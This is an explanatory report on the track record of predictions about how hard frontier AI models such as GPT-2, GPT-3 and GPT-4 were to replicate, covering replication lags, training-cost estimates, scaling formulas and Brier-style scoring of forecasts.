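# The track record of predictions about how hard frontier AI capabilities are to replicate

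## What counts as replicating an AI capability, and how can a prediction about it be scored?

When a company builds an AI model that can do something no earlier model could, other developers usually follow. People have tried to predict who will follow, how soon and at what cost since at least 2019, when OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 over fears of misuse. The predictions now extend to Claude Mythos, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced in April 2026. They matter because a company that withholds a dangerous model gains only as much time as its rivals need to catch up, and a government that restricts exports of AI chips is assuming that its competitors cannot easily do without them.

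Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Whether a prediction about them came true often depends on what the forecaster meant by "replicate", which is easier to see if you know roughly how models are made.

### How developers train and run a language model

A language model predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard account, in which the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The model computes these probabilities from its weights, a very large set of numbers that are random at the start of training. The training program takes a stretch of real text, checks how much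 probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens, or trillions for recent models. Further rounds of training on more specialised material then turn the model into an assistant or improve its reasoning.

Running the finished model leaves the weights unchanged. The user supplies some text, the model produces probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and can also modify it by training it further.

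Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The trained model uses roughly two operations per weight to produce a token, so training took about as much arithmetic as generating 900 billion tokens. OpenAI had to pay for all of that training before it had a product. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer takes on legal duties.

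In money the difference is just as plain. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies written in 2022, put the computing cost of GPT-3's last training run at about $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. Renting the hardware to run BLOOM, a freely downloadable model of almost the same size, cost about $240 a day, and in that day one copy could write 150 million English words. Training also needs many chips working together for a long time. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, the account of a GPT-3 copy built at Meta, report using 992 of the best chips then on sale, with at least 35 manual restarts for hardware failures over two months. (A company with millions of customers can still spend more on running a model than it spent on training it, but that bill grows with use.)

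### Four achievements that go by one name

Predictions about replication often run together four things that need quite different resources:

- Strict replication is training a new model to the same design and performance as an existing one. Rethink Priorities required an identical architecture, random starting weights and a score within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.
- Matching is reaching the same measured capability by any route, with any design.
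- Getting hold of the weights requires no training at all. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model is reachable only through its developer's service.
- Being able to run the model takes enough hardware and some skill. Quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, reduces the memory needed.

Strict replication is the rarest of these because a developer with the money to copy a design usually prefers to improve on it. Rethink Priorities counted nine models in GPT-3's class that other teams developed before Meta's copy appeared, all by modifying known methods. A forecaster who predicted that few would replicate GPT-3 could be correct in the strict sense but badly misleading about how many companies would soon have a model as good.

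A capability can reach a new holder by four routes:

- Fresh training: a developer trains its own model from scratch, with published, rediscovered or new methods.
- Distillation: a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- Open release: a developer publishes the weights.
- Leak or theft: the weights get out without the developer's consent.

### Choices that change the answer

Whether the prediction "someone will replicate GPT-3 within a year" came true depends on what counts as replication. DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished training a larger model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Rae and colleagues found that Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks with comparable results. But DeepMind did not announce Gopher for another year, and researchers outside the big laboratories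 had no equivalent to download until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after GPT-3. Meta gave out the weights only on request.

| What has to happen | When it happened | Months after GPT-3's publication | "Within a year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another laboratory trains a better model | DeepMind finishes Gopher, December 2020 | 7 | True |
| That laboratory announces it | DeepMind publishes the Gopher paper, December 2021 | about 18 | False |
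| Someone copies GPT-3 on purpose and shares the weights with approved researchers | Meta announces OPT-175B, May 2022 | about 23 | False |
| Anyone may download a similar model | The BigScience collaboration releases BLOOM, July 2022 | about 26 | False |
| Anyone may download a clearly better model | Probably not by mid-November 2022 | more than 29 | False |

Small changes in definition could change some of these entries. OPT-175B only narrowly counts as a replica, because its average accuracy over 14 benchmarks was about 2% below GPT-3's, and Rethink Priorities calls its own 2% limit somewhat arbitrary. A 1% limit would remove the only successful replica from the table. The seven-month figure is also inconsistent, because it starts at GPT-3's publication but ends with a finished training run. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later than it could have.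 The gap between finished models was therefore probably eleven months or more, which is close enough to a year that the only "true" in the table is uncertain.

For newer models, the measured lag still depends on whether we count from internal access or public release. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Unless otherwise specified, lag here means the time from one model's public release to another's. Outsiders can check this measure, though it misses whatever companies keep to themselves.

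Cost is similarly ambiguous. Final-run cost is the computing cost of the training run that produced the model. Total development cost adds the experiments, failed runs, data and staff. Rethink Priorities estimated that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million and all its computing cost $49 million, so "about ten million dollars" would be roughly right for the final run but only about a fifth of the total computing cost. The gap has since widened at the frontier. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Company-wide expenses are larger still. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion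 on training models.

The distinction matters to a follower because exploration is the part it can hope to skip. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its outputs, or learn that something is possible and aim for it. If followers save this way, final runs should make up a larger share of their spending than of the leader's. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

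Whether a prediction comes true also depends on who is doing the copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Seven months was also enough for DeepMind to replicate GPT-3, but it was far too short for a university. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that no academic group, very small company or independent collective had built a comparable model alone in the two years after GPT-3, mainly because they lacked computing power. A prediction that others will have a capability within a year may therefore be true for a large rival but false for a small firm. Forecasts about individuals usually concern running a model, since hardly any individual could train one.

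Lag can be measured backward or forward. The backward lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only when both improve at the same rate. Suppose the leader scores 6 points higher than the follower and gains 18 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The backward lag is then 6/18 of a year, or four months, and the forward lag is 6/12 of a year, or six months.

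Real models improve in jumps, which makes both lags less precise. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates them for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from a model's results on many benchmarks. No American model had exactly Kimi K3's score, so the analysis uses the nearest ones below and above it, which gives a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward lag to Mythos, counted from its announcement, is roughly 8.6 to 11 months, depending on the trend line. Headlines generally quote the backward lag, which is based on models already released. A company that wants to know how long a withheld capability will stay exclusive needs the forward lag, which is always partly a forecast.

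### From outcome to verdict

To score a prediction, one needs to know who made it, when, what they expected and what happened. The verdict is then one of four:

- "Judged it too hard": others got there sooner, more cheaply or with fewer resources than the forecaster expected.
- "Judged it too easy": it took longer, cost more, or fewer developers managed it.
- "About right": the outcome fell inside the forecaster's range, or close to a single stated figure.
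- "Cannot be scored": the wording is too loose, the evidence is secret, or the date has not yet come.

A forecaster can be right about the timing and wrong about the price, in which case the two parts deserve separate verdicts.

Loose wording is the most common obstacle to scoring a prediction. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can score without deciding how accurate "reliable" is. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 can be scored directly. He allows that a vague statement can still be judged if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. By that rule, "nobody will match GPT-3 for ten years" is wrong, but "someone will replicate GPT-3 within a year" cannot be scored unless the surrounding text makes its meaning clear. Secrecy can make even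 precise predictions hard to score. Someone scoring forecasts in the summer of 2021 would have had no way of knowing about Gopher, which was still secret.

Where a forecaster gave a probability, a finer measure is available. The Brier score, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it, is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

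Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by forecasting 50% every time.

The Brier score squares the error, which gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is 30% and says so has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If they say 10% instead, it rises to 0.25. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list as an alternative, lacks this property. Under that rule, the same person's expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying the event is impossible.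 However, one Brier score on one event is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, and a hundred people forecasting the same model release are closer to one test than to a hundred.

Most predictions about replication carry no probability, so they can be scored as right or wrong, but nobody can tell whether the forecaster was sure or guessing. Predictions also vary in difficulty. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes how Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, graded the difficulty of old predictions from one (already generally known) to five (prescient, with no trend to go on). For AI, a natural test of difficulty is whether the forecast was more accurate than assuming that the next replication lag will equal the last one.

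The choice of predictions can distort a record before anyone scores it. Muehlhauser complains that most writing on long-range forecasting is anecdotal, with defenders listing forecasts that look prescient and sceptics listing embarrassing ones. *The track record of futurists seems fine* avoided this by starting from three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than their foresight. Arb, which was commissioned to check them, collected every prediction it could find in 475 files of their non-fiction. Asimov got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Nobody chose the well-known predictions about AI replication that way. People remember them because the speaker was prominent, because a company used them to justify withholding a model, or because they failed spectacularly. Dull forecasts that came true on schedule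 are harder to find. The published outcomes are also skewed towards success, because teams that give up on copying a model often publish nothing. So even if most of the remembered predictions overestimated how hard copying would be, most forecasters may not have done so.

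## How well did people judge the replication of GPT-2 and GPT-3?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and could write a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including fake news, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It published a paper on the method and a version with 124 million weights, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size.

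OpenAI wrote that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce GPT-2's results, and that withholding the weights would limit who could do so first and give people time to discuss the consequences. In May it decided to release steadily larger versions in stages while sharing the full model with selected partners. It released a version with 355 million weights that month and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019).

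### GPT-2: a good estimate on the second day

The most detailed forecast appeared a day after the announcement, in Howard (2019), *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of a copy by starting from OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight graphics chips a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights. Howard guessed that faster algorithms and longer training would cancel each other out, so a copy would need 80 chips for a month. Amazon rented spare eight-chip servers for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that. He expected at least a couple of months to pass before another organisation succeeded.

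*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), an essay in The Gradient by the Stanford student Eric Zelikman, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. But Zelikman thought an implementation would probably be online within a few months, perhaps from a collective that wanted to spite OpenAI or from a hostile government.

Others moved at about that speed. In May, three months after the announcement, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model similar to GPT-2, but withheld its larger versions. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced a full-size copy of GPT-2. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes about 200 hours of work, €600 to €800 of his own money, and around a week on a powerful cluster that Google lent him for free. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless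 someone persuaded him not to, but in the end he withheld them. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports beginner's errors in his tests, such as mixing training text with evaluation text.

In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Later that month two master's students at Brown University, who had no previous experience with language models, published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the cloud computing for their training run at about $50,000, although Google had donated it. On most datasets their model had a similar perplexity to OpenAI's (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The students had written to OpenAI several times to check details but never got the answers they needed, so they could not confirm that they had replicated GPT-2 exactly.

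| Who and when | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | Some researchers can reproduce GPT-2 | More than five groups did so within about six months | About right |
| Howard, February 2019 | A copy costs about $50,000, perhaps double | The Brown students valued their run at about $50,000 | About right |
| Howard, February 2019 | At least a couple of months until another organisation succeeds | Grover after about three months, a public full-size model after six | About right |
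| Howard, February 2019 | Small organisations without about $100,000 cannot use the technology at this scale | Two students trained a copy on donated hardware and gave it away | Judged it too hard |
| Zelikman in The Gradient, 2019 | Probably online within a few months | Online after about six months | About right |
| Gokaslan and colleagues, August 2019 | An "overwhelming number" of interested parties could replicate GPT-2 | Nobody can count those who could have but did not | Cannot be scored |

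Howard's cost estimate was partly lucky, since he priced a different kind of chip from the one the students used and guessed at the training time. The forecast was also easy by later standards, because GPT-2 was an enlarged version of a model OpenAI had already published, and anyone who knew that model's training cost could scale it up. He was clearly wrong only about who would have access. He mentioned that Google gave hardware to qualifying researchers, but still assumed that replicating the model required $100,000.

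Gokaslan and colleagues thought their success undermined OpenAI's strategy, which in their view relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate and on copiers needing specialist knowledge. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had said that copies were possible. The replication was also easy largely because the students could adapt Grover's code, keep most of its training settings and use the text encoder that OpenAI had published with its small models. Still, once those pieces were public, two beginners could do the rest, which makes it hard to believe that the strategy kept the number of possible copiers small.

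The six-month figure partly reflects restraint. The Grover team and the software company Hugging Face both chose staged releases of their own, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. The public could have had a full-size model sooner if any of the groups OpenAI spoke to in private had been less cautious. The tools the copiers published stayed in use, whatever they decided about their weights. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the students' training data almost 500,000 times a month.

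In 2024, Jack Clark looked back on the GPT-2 announcement he had helped write for OpenAI and compared such foresight to financial trading, where a person can be right about the future and still have little chance of timing it correctly (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). The timing of GPT-2's replication, at least, turned out to be quite predictable.

### Why GPT-3 was harder to copy

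Anyone who took GPT-2 as a guide in May 2020 would have expected a rival to GPT-3 by about the end of that year. DeepMind matched that estimate almost exactly, finishing Gopher in December. Smaller companies took some months longer. The start-up AI21 Labs had Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model of about GPT-3's size, by around June 2021. Universities, independent groups and anyone hoping to download the weights waited much longer. GPT-3 had taken about a hundred times as much computing as GPT-2, so it could not be replicated in a week on borrowed hardware. OpenAI had also released no weights for any version of GPT-3 and sold access through its own service.

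Leahy tried again with EleutherAI, an independent research collective he co-founded. Sid Black, the main developer of its largest model, said the founding goal was to replicate GPT-3. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied free computing because it wanted to test its new hardware. In February 2022 EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It used at most about a third of GPT-3's training compute and performed clearly worse. The goal had no deadline, so it cannot be scored as a forecast, but a skilled and enthusiastic team fell well short after a year and a half of work.

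Other outsiders needed bigger sponsors. French research agencies gave BLOOM's developers a computing grant worth roughly $3.4 million. The Chinese start-up Zhipu AI supplied 96 eight-chip servers to the Tsinghua University team that announced GLM-130B in August 2022. GLM-130B scored about one percentage point above GPT-3 on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and about nine points above on another collection of tasks. The team chose which results to highlight, so the model's true advantage was probably smaller.

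Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study, investigated what had held developers back. He spent about 500 hours on nine case studies and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He concluded that the main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by a lack of engineering skill. Access to data and ideas mattered much less, because data was cheap by comparison and developers had published most of the ideas.

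Google and DeepMind were exceptions. Both already had the chips, engineers and data. Cottier thought they lacked only the confidence that a much larger language model would be worth the money, and that GPT-3 gave them that confidence. He estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. If he is right, OpenAI gave away the most valuable information by showing that the model worked, and keeping the weights secret could not undo that. Howard made the same point in 2019, when he wrote that showing a problem can be solved is usually harder than the engineering.

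### What a copy cost in 2022

Meta's OPT-175B gave Cottier a direct comparison with the original:

| Estimate | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run cost | $12 million (90% range $5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
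| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The final training run had become about seven times cheaper in two years, mostly because Meta used a newer generation of Nvidia chip that could be up to six times as efficient for this job. Meta also ran its chips at 47% of their theoretical speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3, if both developers measured this in the same way.

The second row of the table is less reliable than the first because Cottier estimated total computing by multiplying the final run's computing by about three, a factor based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. EleutherAI had spent only a third of its computing on preliminary work, which implies a factor of 1.5, though its members had practised on smaller models first and thought they had been lucky.

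Cottier also worked out how far money could make up for inexperience. His model of a project's computing bill is:

total cost = (cost at full chip speed) × K × D ÷ U

K is total computing divided by the computing in the final run, D is the price the developer pays as a share of the ordinary rental price, and U is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the developer achieves. At 2022 rental prices, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations would have cost about $0.82 million on chips running at their full theoretical speed.

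Nobody achieves that. A top laboratory might reach half of full speed, use as much computing for preliminary work as for the final run, and own its hardware at 30% of the rental price. It would pay $0.82 million × 2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or about $1 million. A less experienced team might reach 30% of full speed, devote only a fifth of its computing to the final run, and get a 37% discount for renting by the year. It would pay $0.82 million × 5 × 0.63 ÷ 0.3, or about $8.6 million. Cottier concluded that only the best three to seven laboratories could manage on about $2 million, while four people with two years' combined experience could manage on $10 million. He was 70% confident that this was broadly accurate. His conclusion fits the record reasonably well, since EleutherAI's team had the experience but was never offered $10 million.

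### The cheaper recipe

All these figures assume that the copier follows GPT-3's design. In March 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann published evidence that the design was wasteful. The team had trained hundreds of models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their loss, the average penalty a model incurs for giving low probability to the token that actually came next:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

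N is the number of weights and D is now the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the second term (model size) is 0.06 and the third (amount of training text) is 0.25, which gives a loss of about 2.00. Most of the avoidable loss comes from having too little text. OpenAI could have trained a much smaller model on more text and reached the same loss with less computation.

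To find out how much less, Cottier combined this formula with the usual approximation that training compute is 6 × N × D. Once the amount of compute is fixed, choosing the number of weights also settles the number of tokens, so there is one best size of model for each budget. He lowered the budget until the best available loss was equal to GPT-3's:

| | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Training compute (FLOP) |
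|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | about 2.00 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Cheapest equivalent | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 0.14 | 0.17 | about 2.00 | 1.05 × 10²³ |

The cheaper recipe uses a third of the compute and less than a tenth of the parameters. Cottier estimated that the final training run would cost about $290,000 for a developer with its own hardware and $960,000 for one renting at full price. The smaller size may matter even more than the savings, because a model with 15 billion parameters is much easier to split across chips, and EleutherAI had already trained a larger one.

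Two models with the same loss can still differ on particular tasks, so Cottier's figure was a prediction that needed testing. In September 2022 MosaicML, an American company that sold training services and so had an interest in making training look affordable, advertised GPT-3 quality for under $500,000. Its proposed model had 30 billion weights and used 610 billion training tokens, which works out at 1.1 × 10²³ operations and, by the same formula, a loss of 2.01. These calculations agreed with Cottier's.

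Meta provided the test in February 2023 with LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion weights. Meta trained it on a trillion tokens, using about 7.8 × 10²² operations, a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. By Meta's measurements, it scored 46.9% on MMLU against GPT-3's 43.9%. It also beat GPT-3 on five of seven common-sense and reading tests for which Meta had both scores. Its largest lead was 78.1% to 60.5% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and its smallest was 79.2% to 78.9% on choosing the right ending for a story. It lost narrowly on the other two, which covered everyday physics and elementary science.

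The model took about 135,000 chip-hours to train. At a typical rental price of $2 an hour, that is $270,000, close to Cottier's lower figure and well within MosaicML's. Both were about right on the cost of the final run and, if anything, a little cautious about the compute. But this comparison covers only matching GPT-3 as it stood in 2020, not matching the version OpenAI sold, which it had kept improving.

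### Was OPT-175B really a copy?

The same distinction complicates the 23-month figure. OPT-175B barely met Cottier's definition of a replica, and people who used both models widely reported that it was much worse than GPT-3 in practice. Some may have unfairly compared it with OpenAI's improved version of GPT-3. Meta's benchmark comparison relied mainly on scores OpenAI published in 2020, so it doesn't show how the two models compared in use.

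Cottier later accepted the objection. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable overall than GPT-3. He also said that if he were starting again, he probably would not count OPT-175B as a successful replication.

Without OPT-175B, the 23 months become a minimum. No one else is known to have finished a deliberate copy of GPT-3, and after LLaMA-13B nobody had much reason to try. A better measure is how long outsiders waited for weights that were at least as good:

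| Model | Who could get the weights | Months after GPT-3 | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | Approved researchers | about 23 | Close on benchmarks, worse in use |
| GLM-130B, August 2022 | Approved applicants | about 27 | Probably better |
| LLaMA-13B, February 2023 | Approved researchers, until a leak days later | about 33 | Better on most benchmarks |
| MPT-30B, June 2023 | Anyone | about 37 | Better, according to its developer MosaicML |

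The wait was therefore between two and a quarter and three years, depending on whether access that requires approval counts. The seven-month figure for Gopher does not change, so the gap between the best-equipped rival and the general public is wider than Cottier first reported. His estimate of $1.7 million for OPT-175B's final training run also understates what a faithful copy would have cost in 2022, because OPT-175B was a weaker model.

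### Cottier's own forecasts

Cottier also made predictions about the years after his study, and four of them can be compared with what followed.

| Prediction, late 2022 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 more developers of GPT-3-like models by August 2024, if talent is no barrier | Public evidence points to far fewer | Judged it too easy |
| About 20 more, after allowing for talent | Probably 20 or somewhat more | About right |
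| 70%: Google, DeepMind and OpenAI will publish less about their language models | OpenAI and Google stopped disclosing basic facts about their best models | About right |
| 65%: Google will open-source fewer of its best language models | Google's best models stayed closed, but it released many smaller ones | Cannot be scored |

Cottier based the figure of 100 on the roughly ten developers that had built GPT-3-like models by August 2022. The cheaper recipe had cut the cost by a factor of three, and he guessed that ten times as many developers could now afford to build such a model, because a few organisations are very rich and many more are moderately rich. He then cut 100 to 20 by intuition to allow for the shortage of skilled engineers. He was less confident in this calculation than in his main cost estimates.

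Epoch AI's list of large models is the closest thing to a count of what followed. In April 2024 it contained 81 models that had taken more than 10²³ operations to train, the same threshold that Cottier used. But the list counted models, not developers, and Google, Meta and several others had more than one each. It also included image generators, game-playing systems and models from before August 2022, whereas Cottier meant only language models that use all their weights on every token. These differences all make the number of new developers smaller than 81. Counting unpublished models and those from the four months to August would raise the number, but probably not to 100.

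Twenty is much easier to reach. The newcomers included an Emirati state-funded institute (Falcon-40B, 2.4 × 10²³ operations), the financial-data company Bloomberg (BloombergGPT, also about 2.4 × 10²³), and the Chinese companies 01.AI (Yi-34B, about 6 × 10²³) and DeepSeek (its 67-billion-weight model, about 8 × 10²³). MosaicML, Anthropic, Alibaba, Cohere and IBM were also newcomers. In the two years after GPT-3, Cottier had found no state laboratory that built such a model by itself and no company outside the AI business that built one, but by the middle of 2023 there was at least one of each.

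Cottier's adjustment for talent was the important step. His cost calculation was sound, as LLaMA-13B showed, but the number of organisations that could pay for a model did not reliably predict how many would build one. A lack of skill is one explanation. Another, which his estimate leaves out, is that Meta and others began releasing good models for free, so companies had little reason to spend half a million dollars training their own.

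The outcome on publication was clear within months. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute, hardware and data, all of which it had disclosed at least in part for GPT-3. Google introduced PaLM 2 in May without disclosing its size. Cottier had argued that commercial advantage would push the leading laboratories towards secrecy, and the 70% forecast now looks slightly low.

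His forecast about Google is harder to judge because he set no date and did not say which models counted. Google's best language model in 2022, PaLM, was already closed, so Google had little left to withdraw among its top models. From February 2024, Google released the weights of its smaller Gemma models but kept those of its flagship Gemini models private. Its flagships therefore stayed closed, but Google became more open if all its strong models are counted.

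## How quickly were ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched, and who saw it coming?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on GPT-3.5, an improved GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to hold a conversation. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. It was harder to match than GPT-3 had been, and OpenAI had become more secretive, so competitors had much less information. People still quote two predictions from that spring about whether anyone could match GPT-4, and they contradict each other almost completely.

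### Hopeless, or already happening

In June 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions in New Delhi. According to Goyal (2023), in *Totally hopeless but it's your job to try*, one came from Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google's Indian business and by then managing director of the investment firm Peak XV Partners. Anandan asked about the prospects for an Indian start-up building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products rely on. DailyAI quotes Altman as replying that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He added that start-ups shouldn't try, that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both.

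Altman gave no date and did not define competing. His remark most naturally means that a small team with a modest budget could not train a model as good as OpenAI's, and Storyboard18 describes it that way. When Altman returned to India in February 2025, he told the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, that people had perhaps taken the remark out of context. He said he had made it at a particular moment in the scaling of models, and that he still thought staying at the frontier was expensive.

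A Google engineer had reached the opposite conclusion two months before Altman spoke. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the engineer's leaked internal memo on 4 May 2023 for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the writer as Luke Sernau and dated the memo to early April, although the memo's timeline runs to 15 April.

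Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, because outsiders were improving free models faster than the two companies could improve their own. The outsiders had started from LLaMA, whose weights had leaked in March. Sernau wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

The argument relied on a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

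new weights = W + B × A

A typical matrix in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 82,000 numbers, about 320 times fewer. Training the correction takes so little memory that one person could do it in an evening on a good home computer. Sernau expected these corrections to accumulate. One person would add instruction-following, someone else would add dialogue or reasoning, and before long the improved small model would overtake a larger one that was expensive to retrain.

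The evidence for this was thin. Vicuna, a university group's chat model, had reached "parity" with Google's Bard, but GPT-4 was the judge and Sernau called the method suspect. Users preferred Berkeley's Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference in more than half of comparisons, but that figure includes every tie. Open Assistant won 48.3% of human preferences against ChatGPT's 51.7%. The Koala and Open Assistant tests measured which answers people liked in short exchanges, and a model can learn to sound like ChatGPT without learning to solve the same problems. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

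### When the free models caught up

In SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) later ran a better test. They tested the leading models of 2023 and 2024 on four benchmarks covering school mathematics, short programming tasks, trivia and exam questions, rescaled the results so that the best was 100, and averaged the four. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sold to programmers, scored 75.7. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, scored 39.9. It was newer than any model Sernau had seen and had 70 billion weights, more than five times as many as the models he thought were barely distinguishable from ChatGPT.

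When an open model first matched ChatGPT depends on the test. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and reported that it equalled or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues put the date at July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. Their date is probably late, because they tested only one leading open model at a time and one of their benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, did not exist until June 2024. The lag from ChatGPT's launch was therefore between 12 and 20 months.

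There is more agreement about GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, according to a November 2024 study by Epoch AI that TIME reported. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds a lag of more than a year on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the same benchmark, Anthropic's closed model Claude 3 Opus was a significant advance over GPT-4 in March 2024, 12 months after GPT-4's release. The public therefore got a model that matched GPT-4 only about four months after the customers of a well-funded rival got a better one. The comparable gap for GPT-3 was about eight months, from DeepMind's announcement of a better model to the release of weights that were probably as good as GPT-3's.

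Llama 3.1 405B matched a model from the previous year. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open models competitive with closed ones, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the new model was on par with the best closed models. *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, a commentary published at the time, judged this closer to the truth than earlier claims of the kind but ranked the model below GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, the strongest closed models then available.

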